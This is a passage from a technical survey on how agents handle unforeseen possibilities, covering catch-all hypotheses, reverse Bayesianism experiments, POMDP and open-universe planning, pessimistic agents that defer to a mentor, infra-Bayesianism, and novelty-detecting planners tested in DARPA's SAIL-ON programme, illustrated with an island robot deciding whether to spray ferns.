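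New ideas often arrive with evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes *extended Bayesianism*, a rule that covers both at once and reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when awareness doesn't grow. Sometimes the mention of a possibility is itself evidence. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies contracts in which one party can make the other aware of new possibilities, and may do so for its own advantage. The paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of counterpart that the newly informed party cannot rule out.

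### Something not on the list

The robot could reserve some probability in advance for "something not on my list", instead of finding some for spiders later. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this hypothesis the catch-all in 1970, but he left it out of the calculations and applied the laws of probability only within the set of hypotheses being considered in a particular investigation.

The open-minded Bayesianism of Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) includes a catch-all hypothesis but gives it no definite probability. If its unknown probability is x, "beetle" has probability 0.6(1 − x) and "moth" has 0.4(1 − x). The ratio is 1.5 whatever x is, so the robot can compare the hypotheses it has without saying how likely it is that all of them are wrong. When the robot thinks of "spider", it takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all.

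Critics object that the catch-all makes no predictions. Suppose the robot gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and then finds a silk thread in the trap. It estimates the chance of finding silk as 0.01 after a visit from a beetle and 0.05 after one from a moth. It has no obvious way to estimate the chance after a visit from "something else". If it chooses 0.01, the probability of the catch-all falls to 0.09, and if it chooses 0.5, the probability rises to 0.83. The robot can still compare beetles with moths, but it can't use the thread to decide whether to look for a third explanation.

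This problem affects *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines several theories of consciousness to estimate whether a system is conscious. The researchers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but didn't know what probability to give it or what it would predict. They warn that their combined results reflect only the theories on their list.

Steele and Stefánsson have a deeper worry about the catch-all "everything else", which means all possibilities except those the agent has listed. An agent that can't describe the unlisted possibilities may not have a clear idea of what "all possibilities" includes. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent can use a catch-all but deny that rationality requires one.

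In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the catch-all by arguing that we can know a good deal about a hypothesis without being able to spell it out. Someone given an unopened book by a lover of experimental writing may reasonably think it is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if they can't name another genre. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has proposed the true theory yet. Conversely, we can understand two theories well and have no idea which is more likely.

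The robot's insect records support this argument. Its Good–Turing estimate of 0.12 for a new species is a catch-all probability based on data. But the estimate doesn't indicate whether the new species would leave silk in a trap, so it addresses only half of the critics' objection.

De Canson also argues that standard Bayesian theory already requires a catch-all. An agent that can consider "beetle" and "moth" must also be able to consider "neither", because the theory's set of propositions must include negations and combinations. On this view, thinking of spiders splits "neither" into "spider" and "something else" without enlarging the set of possibilities, so all awareness growth is refinement. If the robot had given "neither" 0.2, it might now give 0.15 to spiders and 0.05 to the remainder, leaving beetles at 0.48 and moths at 0.32.

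This makes room for a new possibility, but it doesn't settle whether the old ratios should stay fixed. The ratio changes in Steele and Stefánsson's film example, which is already a refinement.

De Canson's account also has trouble with an agent that is certain its list is complete. De Canson treats this certainty as a logical mistake, of a kind that Bayesian theory already handles badly in other areas. A robot with a closed list of species is in this position unless its designers add an "other" option, which they would have to word carefully. "None of these descriptions is correct" would cover a lichen, which is made up of more than one species, but "species: other" would not, because it still assumes that the specimen belongs to a single species.

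### What people do

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters next showed them a second urn containing a new prize and emptied it into the first. The participants gave new estimates, with payments designed to reward honest answers.

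Participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes, as they should have. In slides on *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that the average change in the ratio between the two estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 across the four versions of the experiment. The change was statistically significant in one version, but very small. Individuals were less consistent than the averages, with only 68 of 343 keeping exactly the same ratio.

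Few participants reserved any probability for the unknown. Half the versions came with a warning that new kinds of ball might be added to the urn. Even so, 182 of the 193 people who received this warning gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1.

In the second experiment, 174 participants drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns without knowing which colours were inside. After each draw they estimated the probability of every colour seen so far and of "any other". The ratios again showed no systematic change when a new colour appeared. Participants' expectations of new colours fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of them still expected one after 30 draws.

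When a new colour did appear, people gave that colour and any further new ones more probability in total than they had previously given to "any other". Becker and colleagues interpret this as a known bias towards giving a possibility more probability once someone describes its parts. However, some of the increase may be reasonable, because drawing a new colour is evidence that the urn contains it. In the earlier example with a = 2.5, the Chinese restaurant process gives a new kind a probability of 0.2 before the spider appears, and spiders and further new kinds a combined 0.26 afterwards.

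These experiments test the rule where it is least controversial. Adding balls to an urn doesn't affect the balls already there, so the true ratio between the old prizes stays the same, and even the rule's critics would expect a sensible person to keep it. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also covers situations in which the old world might have been replaced entirely. In those situations, participants eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one.

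## Choosing actions when the model may be missing something

An agent has to act on the probabilities it assigns to new possibilities, however it sets them. Suppose the robot finds a grey growth on 100 of the island's ferns, and some of those ferns are dying. Nothing in its records matches the growth. The robot has a spray that would kill the growth and must decide whether to use it.

The robot has three hypotheses. The growth may be a parasite that is killing the ferns. It may be harmless, in which case the ferns are dying of something else. Or the ferns may depend on it. The table gives the number of ferns alive at the end of the year in each case.

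| Action | Parasite (0.6) | Harmless (0.38) | Ferns depend on it (0.02) | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray all the ferns | 90 | 80 | 10 | 84.6 |
| Leave them alone | 40 | 90 | 90 | 60.0 |
| Test first | 84 | 88 | 85 | 85.5 |

To test, the robot sprays five ferns, watches them for a month and then treats the rest based on what happens. Testing has a slightly higher expected number than the other options. If the robot had never thought of the third hypothesis and kept the probabilities of the other two in the same ratio, the expected number would be 86.1 for spraying and 85.6 for testing, so it would spray without testing. If the ferns did depend on the growth, 90 of them would then die.

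### Planning with beliefs

In a POMDP, testing is an action like any other, and the agent needs no special rule for when to do it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After it takes action a and observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O is the probability of the observation, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent predicts how its action has changed the state, then uses Bayes' rule to update that prediction with what it observes.

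To plan, a computer builds a tree of possible actions and observations and works out the belief at each branch. It finds the best final action for each belief and works backwards, averaging over what the agent might observe. The test is worth 85.5 ferns because the robot will spray after one result but not after another. Most problems can't be solved exactly in practice, so planners usually sample branches or beliefs. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists managing invasive species among the applications.

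A user may also want to limit how the agent acts on its beliefs, for example with the rule "spray if the probability of a parasite is high". In *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, Bramblett and Srivastava (2024) let the user write such rules and have the computer choose the probability threshold. They prove that when the number of steps is finite, the infinitely many possible thresholds fall into finitely many groups, and all thresholds in a group have the same expected cost. The computer can therefore search the groups instead of every threshold. Their method assumes a finite list of known objects.

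### Acting on objects nobody has found

An ordinary POMDP makes the same assumption. Vien and Toussaint (2014), in *Model-Based Relational RL When Object Existence is Partially Observable*, point out that when an agent is unsure which objects exist, it actively looks for objects under the best policies. The agent's belief must then cover the existence and properties of objects it has not yet discovered.

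Open-universe models can represent such beliefs, but specifying actions is harder. A plan can't include "trap beetle 38" if nobody has found beetle 38. The beetles are numbered in each possible world, but the robot can't read a number off a real beetle. Actions can use descriptions instead of numbers, but these can give the simulated robot knowledge that the real robot lacks. If the model allowed the action "trap the beetle that is eating fern 7", the simulated robot would catch the right beetle in every possible world, and the planner would choose that action even though the real robot doesn't know which beetle it is.

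In *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2014) extended an open-universe probability language to decision problems. Under their definitions, the model's observations and actions provably match what the agent's sensors and actuators can do. For the island robot, a suitable action would be "trap the insect the camera is now tracking". Their planner, which computes values for a sample of beliefs, can handle an agent that sees a new object and picks it up. They write that earlier systems could neither represent nor solve such cases.

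Later robot planners can add new objects to their beliefs. In Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization*, the robot knows the types of object and their properties, but not the full set of objects. It starts with a separate probability table for each property of each object it knows about, and adds a table when it sees a new object or a person mentions one. If a rescuer says that two victims are probably in the same room, the robot merges the tables for their locations. It splits them again once it has seen where one victim is.

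The planner in Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), *Seeing is Believing*, records each fact as true, false or unknown. If the robot doesn't know whether a drawer is empty, it has a reason to open the drawer, and it adds anything it finds inside to its list of objects. However, the robot can't form hypotheses about objects it hasn't observed, which it would need to do if someone asked for a mug it had never seen. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for service robots in homes and offices, where a complete list of objects would be impractical.

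### Hypotheses from a language model

Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, use a language model to suggest what the unseen objects might be. Their simulated robot receives vague instructions, such as to prepare the kitchen for a party, and many of the objects it needs are behind closed doors. The language model builds a tree of hypotheses in three steps:

1. It suggests several sets of objects that would satisfy the instruction, with a confidence score for each set.
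2. It suggests where each object in a set should end up.
3. For each object that is out of sight, it suggests likely hiding places, again with scores.

Each path through the tree is one hypothesis about what the person wants and where everything is. Its probability is proportional to the product of the scores along the path. A POMDP planner then searches for the best next action. It uses only the objects and containers in the current hypotheses, so the list of actions changes with the belief.

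After each observation, Tru-POMDP deletes the hypotheses that conflict with it. If the total probability of the rest is below 0.3, it prompts the language model for new ones. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of 0.8 place the crisps in the pantry, and the pantry has none. Bayes' rule would scale the remaining hypotheses up from 0.2 to 1, but Tru-POMDP leaves them at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to the new ones. In effect, it treats the failure of most of its hypotheses as evidence that the true one was missing from its list.

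Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens. Each kitchen had up to 40 places where objects could be, of which up to 29 were closed at the start. The robot had to find and place two objects in the easy tasks, three in the medium ones and between four and eight in the hard ones, within ten minutes of planning time. When tasks involved at least three objects, two planners that relied on the language model alone succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. With fuller descriptions of the problem in their prompts, they reached about 40 per cent. A third planner called the language model repeatedly during its search and ran out of time on every task. Tru-POMDP outperformed all three and used the fewest language-model tokens.

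The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Planning with only the most likely hypothesis performed much worse, because the robot couldn't recover when that hypothesis was wrong. Asking for complete hypotheses in a single query, without the tree, was worse still. Performance was lowest when the language model received the whole set of hypotheses and chose the action without a search.

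The confidence scores come from the language model, and nothing ensures that they match real frequencies. The experiments also assumed perfect perception and actions that always work. Above all, every hypothesis specifies only where objects are and where they should go. Tang and colleagues leave unknown properties of objects to future work. A language model might suggest that the island's ferns depend on the growth, but this planner would have no state that could represent that dependence.

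### Searching for unknown actions

The robot may also be unaware of an action it could take, such as scraping the growth off or washing it away with seawater. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies this problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose agent can see the whole state. It adds one action, "explore", which may reveal a new action and otherwise changes nothing. The agent has to know that it may be unaware of something, or it would have no reason to explore.

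A discovery function D(j, t) gives the probability that the t-th exploration succeeds when the first t − 1 have failed and j actions remain to be found. This probability rises with t when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each failure rules out a place. It may fall with each failure when someone is looking for a proof, and it stays the same if the agent tries possible actions at random.

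Suppose exactly one action is missing, and the t-th exploration succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance that the first t explorations all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

which falls to zero. Now suppose that the probability of success is 1/(t + 1)². Each factor 1 − 1/(k + 1)² equals k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1). Nearly everything cancels when the factors are multiplied, and the chance that all t explorations fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)).

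| Number of explorations | Chance that all fail, with success probability 1/(t + 1) | Chance that all fail, with success probability 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

In the second case, an agent that explores forever has a 50% chance of never finding the action, even if it knows that the action exists and how much reward it would bring.

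The difference comes from the sum of the success probabilities. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.645. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the chance of total failure is at most e^(−sum), which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If no single probability exceeds c, the chance of total failure is also at least (1 − c)^(sum/c). With c = 1/4 and a sum of 0.645, this lower bound is 0.476, close to the true value of one half.

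Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove that this sum determines whether learning is possible. If D(1, t) is always below 1 and its sum over t is finite, no algorithm can guarantee an average reward within a certain fixed distance of the best in every environment that fits what the agent knows. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX learns to act nearly optimally. The theorem assumes that having more actions left to find never makes discovery harder. Without that assumption, an agent may need to know an upper bound on the number of missing actions.

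Learning can still take far too long. A later version of *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) shows that learning takes polynomial time if the sum of the explorations' success probabilities grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of explorations, and exponential time if it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm. URMAX stops exploring in a state when the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 100 states and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the sum must reach about 9. An agent whose explorations succeed 1 per cent of the time needs about 900 of them. If exploration t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent needs about 12,200. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, it needs more than 10^3,400.

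The agent must know the discovery function in advance, and the island robot would have trouble estimating it from failures. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that a better treatment exists, and that if one does, the robot's t-th search finds it with probability 1/(t + 1)². However long the robot searches without success, its probability that the treatment exists never falls below one third. Halpern, Rong and Saxena leave open what an agent should do when it can't hope to learn.

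The free "explore" action is also unrealistic here, because trying seawater on ferns may kill them. URMAX is also optimistic about actions it already knows of. Until it has tried an action often enough in a state, it plans as if the action led to the highest possible reward. With 100 states, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula for how many trials are enough gives at least 64 billion for each action in each state.

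The guarantee does not protect the ferns either. The theorem compares the agent with what the best policy earns from its worst starting state. If the island has a state in which every fern is dead and none can grow back, even the best policy earns nothing from there, so an agent that killed every fern would meet the standard.

### Assuming the worst

In a complex environment, designers can't list every bad outcome and program an agent to avoid them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this problem with an idealised agent that has a large set of world models and updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule. The agent takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

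In the spraying example, the first two hypotheses have a total probability of 0.98, so with β = 0.95 the agent ignores the third. If it can't run a test, it compares a worst case of 80 ferns for spraying with 40 for leaving them alone, and sprays. With β = 0.99 it includes the third hypothesis, so the worst case for spraying falls to 10 ferns and the agent leaves them alone.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

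Suppose the agent with β = 0.99 is certain that the mentor would spray, and the value of an outcome is the share of ferns alive. The agent's own worst case is 0.40. If it draws the parasite model, spraying is worth 0.90, which is 0.50 more. When the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, this gap exceeds it a quarter of the time. Across all three models, the agent defers to the mentor with probability about 0.23.

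Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, while the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their safety theorem shows that, for any event that has never happened, an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never make it happen for the first time. Nobody has to define the event for the agent or recognise it as bad. The proof pairs the true model with a copy that is identical until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, both models predict the same observations, so the copy loses no probability relative to the true model. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, causing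 the event has a worst-case value of zero.

So the robot would need only a model in which the island behaves as usual until the robot sprays this growth, after which everything is worthless, even if it had no idea that ferns can depend on a growth. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of that model. If w is one in a million and the designers accept a 1 per cent risk, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that having the mentor choose all the actions for a period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's probability, which would raise w as well.

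The same reasoning applies to harmless new actions. For the first use of seawater, or of a new kind of trap, there is also a copy of the true model in which that action ends everything. The agent therefore misses discoveries that its mentor never makes. Cohen and Hutter note that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett.

The theorems also assume that the agent's models include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first assumption is harmless if the class of programs is broad enough. But Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI applies here, since the robot is far smaller than its environment. For the safety theorem, the agent must also consider every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to check within similar limits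 whether the event has occurred. No known computer could run such an agent unless its set of models were very simple. The result about matching the mentor holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, does not require any hypothesis to describe the environment completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and is correct if the set contains the true distribution. A hypothesis can therefore specify some parts of the environment precisely and leave others open. Given a hypothesis, the agent finds each action's lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, then chooses the action for which this value is highest.

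The robot might assume only that the probability of a parasite is at least 0.5 and the probability that the ferns depend on the growth is at most 0.1. The least favourable distribution for spraying then assigns 0.5 to a parasite, 0.1 to dependence and 0.4 to "harmless", so the expected number of living ferns is 78. The least favourable distribution for leaving the ferns alone makes a parasite certain, and the expected number is 40. The robot would therefore spray. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.99 would not, because it gives every model on its list the same weight, however improbable.

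A hypothesis can also make no prediction about some actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a model that predicts the outcome of only one recommended action in each situation. For any other action, it allows every distribution over rewards and next states. If the robot had such a model and the recommended action were to leave the ferns alone, spraying would have a guaranteed value of zero.

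In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved that an agent can learn in this setting. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Here, each action has an unknown credal set instead of an unknown distribution. For one family of such problems, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best guaranteed reward grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The result holds on average, the user must fix the number of rounds beforehand, and it is not known when a computer can run the algorithm efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard methods when agents are judged by their worst-case performance.

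Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because the truth must still lie in one of the sets. Designers can satisfy this condition by making the sets large, but this weakens the guarantees. If any action could lead to any outcome, every action has the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing.

### Whether to spray

The rules disagree most when a test is impossible, for instance because wind would carry the spray to all 100 ferns.

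| Rule | Recommendation | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected number of ferns | Spray | The ferns depend on the growth, and the robot gave this too little probability or none |
| URMAX | Try each known action until its effects are clear, and look for new ones | A trial does permanent damage, or discovery becomes harder too quickly |
| Pessimism, β = 0.95 | Spray, or sometimes ask the mentor | The danger is in a model outside the top 95 per cent |
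| Pessimism, β = 0.99 | Leave the ferns alone, or sometimes ask the mentor | The growth is a parasite, and the robot waits while 60 ferns die |
| Infra-Bayesian, with the limits above | Spray | The true probabilities lie outside the limits |
| Infra-Bayesian, with no prediction about spraying | Leave the ferns alone | The growth is a parasite |

Caution doesn't always favour doing nothing. Letting an unfamiliar growth spread to a hundredth fern may be as unprecedented as spraying the growth, and a pessimistic agent may have models in which either choice leads to disaster. If every option has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks its mentor. A mentor who mistakes the growth for a parasite will tell the agent to spray, and the theorem doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes.

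When the robot can test five ferns, the disagreement nearly disappears. Testing has the highest expected value. Its worst case is 84 ferns, which makes it the best choice for the pessimist at either value of β and for the infra-Bayesian robot that limits the probabilities. A much more pessimistic agent might refuse to spray even five ferns, since that would also be something it had never done.

The test also depends on the model, because the values in the table hold only if a month is long enough to show what the spray does. If ferns that need the growth take a year to die without it, the five sprayed ferns will still look healthy after a month, and the robot will spray the other 95.

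## Planning agents that detect novelty and repair their models

The island robot tests its spray on five ferns to choose among hypotheses that its designers wrote. If the ferns react in a way that none of the hypotheses allows, the robot needs a different model, which it can't get by planning more with the old one. Planning researchers have built agents, many of them symbolic planners, that notice when their predictions fail, work out what has changed and edit their own models.

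### How one missing fact can stop every plan

A symbolic planner describes a situation as a list of facts, such as "the robot is at the tap". Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Designers often write these in a standard language called PDDL. A small model for watering ferns might contain three actions.

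| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | The robot is at A | The robot is at B and no longer at A |
| Fill the tank | The robot is at the tap, and the tap works | The tank is full |
| Water a fern | The robot is at the fern, and the tank is full | The fern is watered, and the tank is empty |

If the robot starts at fern 7 with an empty tank, and its goal is "fern 7 is watered", the planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. It finds one with four steps: go to the tap, fill the tank, go back to fern 7 and water it.

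Every such plan must include filling the tank at the tap, because no other action makes "the tank is full" true. If the tap breaks, the planner finds no plan, even if a full rain barrel stands beside the tap, because the model doesn't include barrels. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues give a similar example in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, where a self-driving car finds a bridge closed and has no concept of a car ferry.

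A wrong effect can do as much damage. Suppose the tap still runs but no longer fills the tank. The robot turns it on, finds the tank empty and makes a new plan that again starts with turning on the tap. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* that agents that only replan fail repeatedly in such cases because they keep using the outdated model.

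Classical planners, like databases, make the closed world assumption that unlisted facts are false. In the 1990s Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld relaxed this assumption with local closed-world statements, which specify that the agent has complete information about one part of the world. A software agent that has just listed the files in a folder knows that the folder holds no others, but can remain unsure about the rest of the disk. Similarly, once the island robot has emptied a trap, it can conclude that the trap holds no moths without assuming that the gully has none.

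Another partial remedy lets goals refer to objects nobody has found yet. In 2010 Kartik Talamadupula and colleagues gave a search-and-rescue robot goals such as reporting any injured people it found, with a reward for each report. The planner could then gain reward by sending the robot into rooms with unknown contents. Both remedies handle only unknown objects of known types. The designers still had to supply the type "injured person", and the island robot couldn't learn about rain barrels from either remedy.

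### What counts as a novelty

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) is about sudden, unannounced changes that make an agent perform worse because its designers did not foresee them or its training data did not cover them. Goel and colleagues define novelty relative to a particular agent. Something is novel if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows, so a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it.

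The two definitions give different results for a beetle species that has always lived on the island but that the robot has never met. Goel and colleagues would count the species as novel to the robot, although nothing on the island has changed. They also count harmless surprises, which the other definition excludes. They call a novelty prohibitive if no plan will work until the agent knows about it, as with the rain barrel when the tap is broken. An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, a beneficial one allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance does neither.

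Even under this broader definition, the agent must be able to represent a novelty, either in its logical language or as sensory data such as an image. Goel and colleagues call the agent's stock of representations a hard limit on what it can capture. The island robot, for example, could register a lichen as an unfamiliar image but could not represent it as a partnership between organisms.

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty, from 2019 to 2023. The programme's researchers sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with changes to chess.

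| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by choice | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that do | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
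| Environment | Features that belong to no particular thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Goel and colleagues, who took part in the programme, sort novelties into ten categories, including separate ones for new attributes of known things and for changes in how the agent senses them. A novelty can belong to more than one category.

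### Predict, compare, edit and replan

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues) divides the agent's work into three parts: detecting a novelty, characterising it by working out what has changed, and accommodating it by changing how the agent acts. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a framework for building agents that do all three. HYDRA uses an extension of PDDL that can describe continuous motion.

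Members of the same team tested the approach on CartPole, a standard problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. The agent's model contains seven adjustable numbers: the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, gravity, the force of a push, and the limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position. As Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, describe it, the agent works in four steps:

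1. It plans a series of pushes and uses the model to predict the state after each one.
2. It carries out the plan, records the actual states and computes an inconsistency score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, it searches for edits to the model that would have predicted the recorded states better.
4. It plans the following episodes with the edited model.

The inconsistency score is

C = Σ γ^i × (distance between observed state i and predicted state i)

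where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. This limits the effect of sensor noise. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the observed states differ from the predictions by 0, 0.1 and 0.3 at steps 0, 1 and 2. The score is 0 + 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.333. If the threshold is 0.2, the agent starts to search.

Each basic edit raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed amount. The agent makes an edit, simulates the same pushes with the new model and scores the result against the recording. Lengthening the pole by one unit might reduce the score to 0.25, and lengthening it by two might reduce it to 0.12, which is below the threshold. The search then stops, and the agent characterises the novelty as "the pole is two units longer". With seven numbers that can each go up or down, there are 14 single edits and 196 sequences of two, so the agent tries the most promising combinations first.

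Because the agent tests its edits on a recording, it needs little new experience. Piotrowski and colleagues made the pole longer at the seventh episode, and also made gravity stronger in one test and the cart lighter in another. On average over five trials, the planning agent returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error guided by reward, lost more performance when the change came. They also lost more than a planner that never repaired its model, because much of that planner's model was still correct.

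The repaired model may still be wrong about what changed. Both tests changed two numbers, but each of the two example repairs in Piotrowski and colleagues' paper changes only one. One lengthens the pole by 0.3, and the other adds 1.0 to gravity. Different edits can have similar effects on a falling pole. If a pole swings from a fixed pivot, making it 10 per cent longer and gravity 10 per cent stronger doesn't change its motion. An agent that only has to balance the pole doesn't need to tell these cases apart.

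### Trials with concealed novelties

Agent designers had often also designed the tests, so the novelties were not truly unexpected. SAIL-ON therefore separated ten teams of agent designers from six teams of evaluators, who kept the novelties secret. The tests covered Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, CartPole, the shooting game Doom, and image and activity recognition. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a military one.

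A trial is a series of games. The evaluators introduce a novelty at a point the agent doesn't know in advance, and it stays for the rest of the series. A strong baseline agent with no method for handling novelty plays the same games. Both agents' scores usually drop when the novelty appears. If the novelty-handling agent is successful, its score then recovers while the baseline's stays low.

The evaluators measure recovery in two ways. One divides the agent's score after the novelty by the baseline's score before it. The other divides the agent's score after the novelty by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's scores after it. If the baseline falls from 100 to 20 and the agent scores 70 after the novelty, the first measure is 0.7 and the second is 70/90, or about 0.78. The evaluators also compute both measures over the first tenth of the games after the novelty, and the second measure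 over the last tenth, to show how fast and how far the agent recovered.

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents' performance hardly dropped because their methods didn't rely on what had changed. The teams also developed ways to characterise novelties, but these did not significantly help the agents adapt.

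### Building a pogo stick

The agent that Goel and colleagues built for SAIL-ON plays Polycraft, a version of Minecraft. It has to gather wood, diamonds, platinum and rubber to make a pogo stick, while a rival competes for the same materials. If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects the action's description and replans. If an action has no effect, the agent can repeat it, look for a missing precondition such as holding a tool, or try related actions. One version can then use reinforcement learning to find another way to get the result.

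The evaluation used 288 novelties, of which the designers knew 216 in advance. Each novelty appeared in three tournaments of 50 games, starting after 5 to 20 normal games. The table gives the results for the basic version, which doesn't use learning. A detection counts as correct if the agent reported a novelty after it appeared and not before.

| Category | Example | Tournaments with correct detection | Later games completed |
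|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A fence blocks access to trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Attributes | Birch trees give no rubber | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Representations | Item names are partly scrambled | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Actors | A thief steals the agent's items | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| Actions | The rival trades items | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Relations | Traders appear in different areas | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64.2% | 65.4% |
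| Environment | Wind moves the player | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Goals | The rival seeks different resources | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Events | Trees rot and regrow | 77.3% | 48.8% |

Overall, the basic agent detected the novelty correctly in 83.3 per cent of tournaments and completed 64.4 per cent of the games that followed. It raised a false alarm in 3.2 per cent of tournaments. Before the novelties appeared, the baseline had scored within 15 per cent of the agent's score, but it did much worse afterwards.

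New kinds of object and actor were easy to detect because the game gives the agent a list of everything in the room, so a new kind shows up as an unfamiliar name. A version of the agent that reported only novelties it found in camera images detected 56.6 per cent of novelties correctly and raised false alarms in 34.1 per cent of tournaments. Changes in other actors' behaviour were harder to detect but often did little harm. When the rival began to mine diamonds first, for example, the basic agent never detected the change but still did well because its own plan happened to collect diamonds early.

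Some of the failures came from shortcuts in the search. Normally the agent attaches a tap to a tree and collects rubber from it. In one novelty, it had to break the tap to get the rubber. The agent never tried this on purpose, because its designers had limited the search for related actions to those involving a single object, and breaking the tap involved both the tap and the tree. It succeeded only when the rival chopped down the tree and the agent, breaking the tap to move it elsewhere, unexpectedly received rubber.

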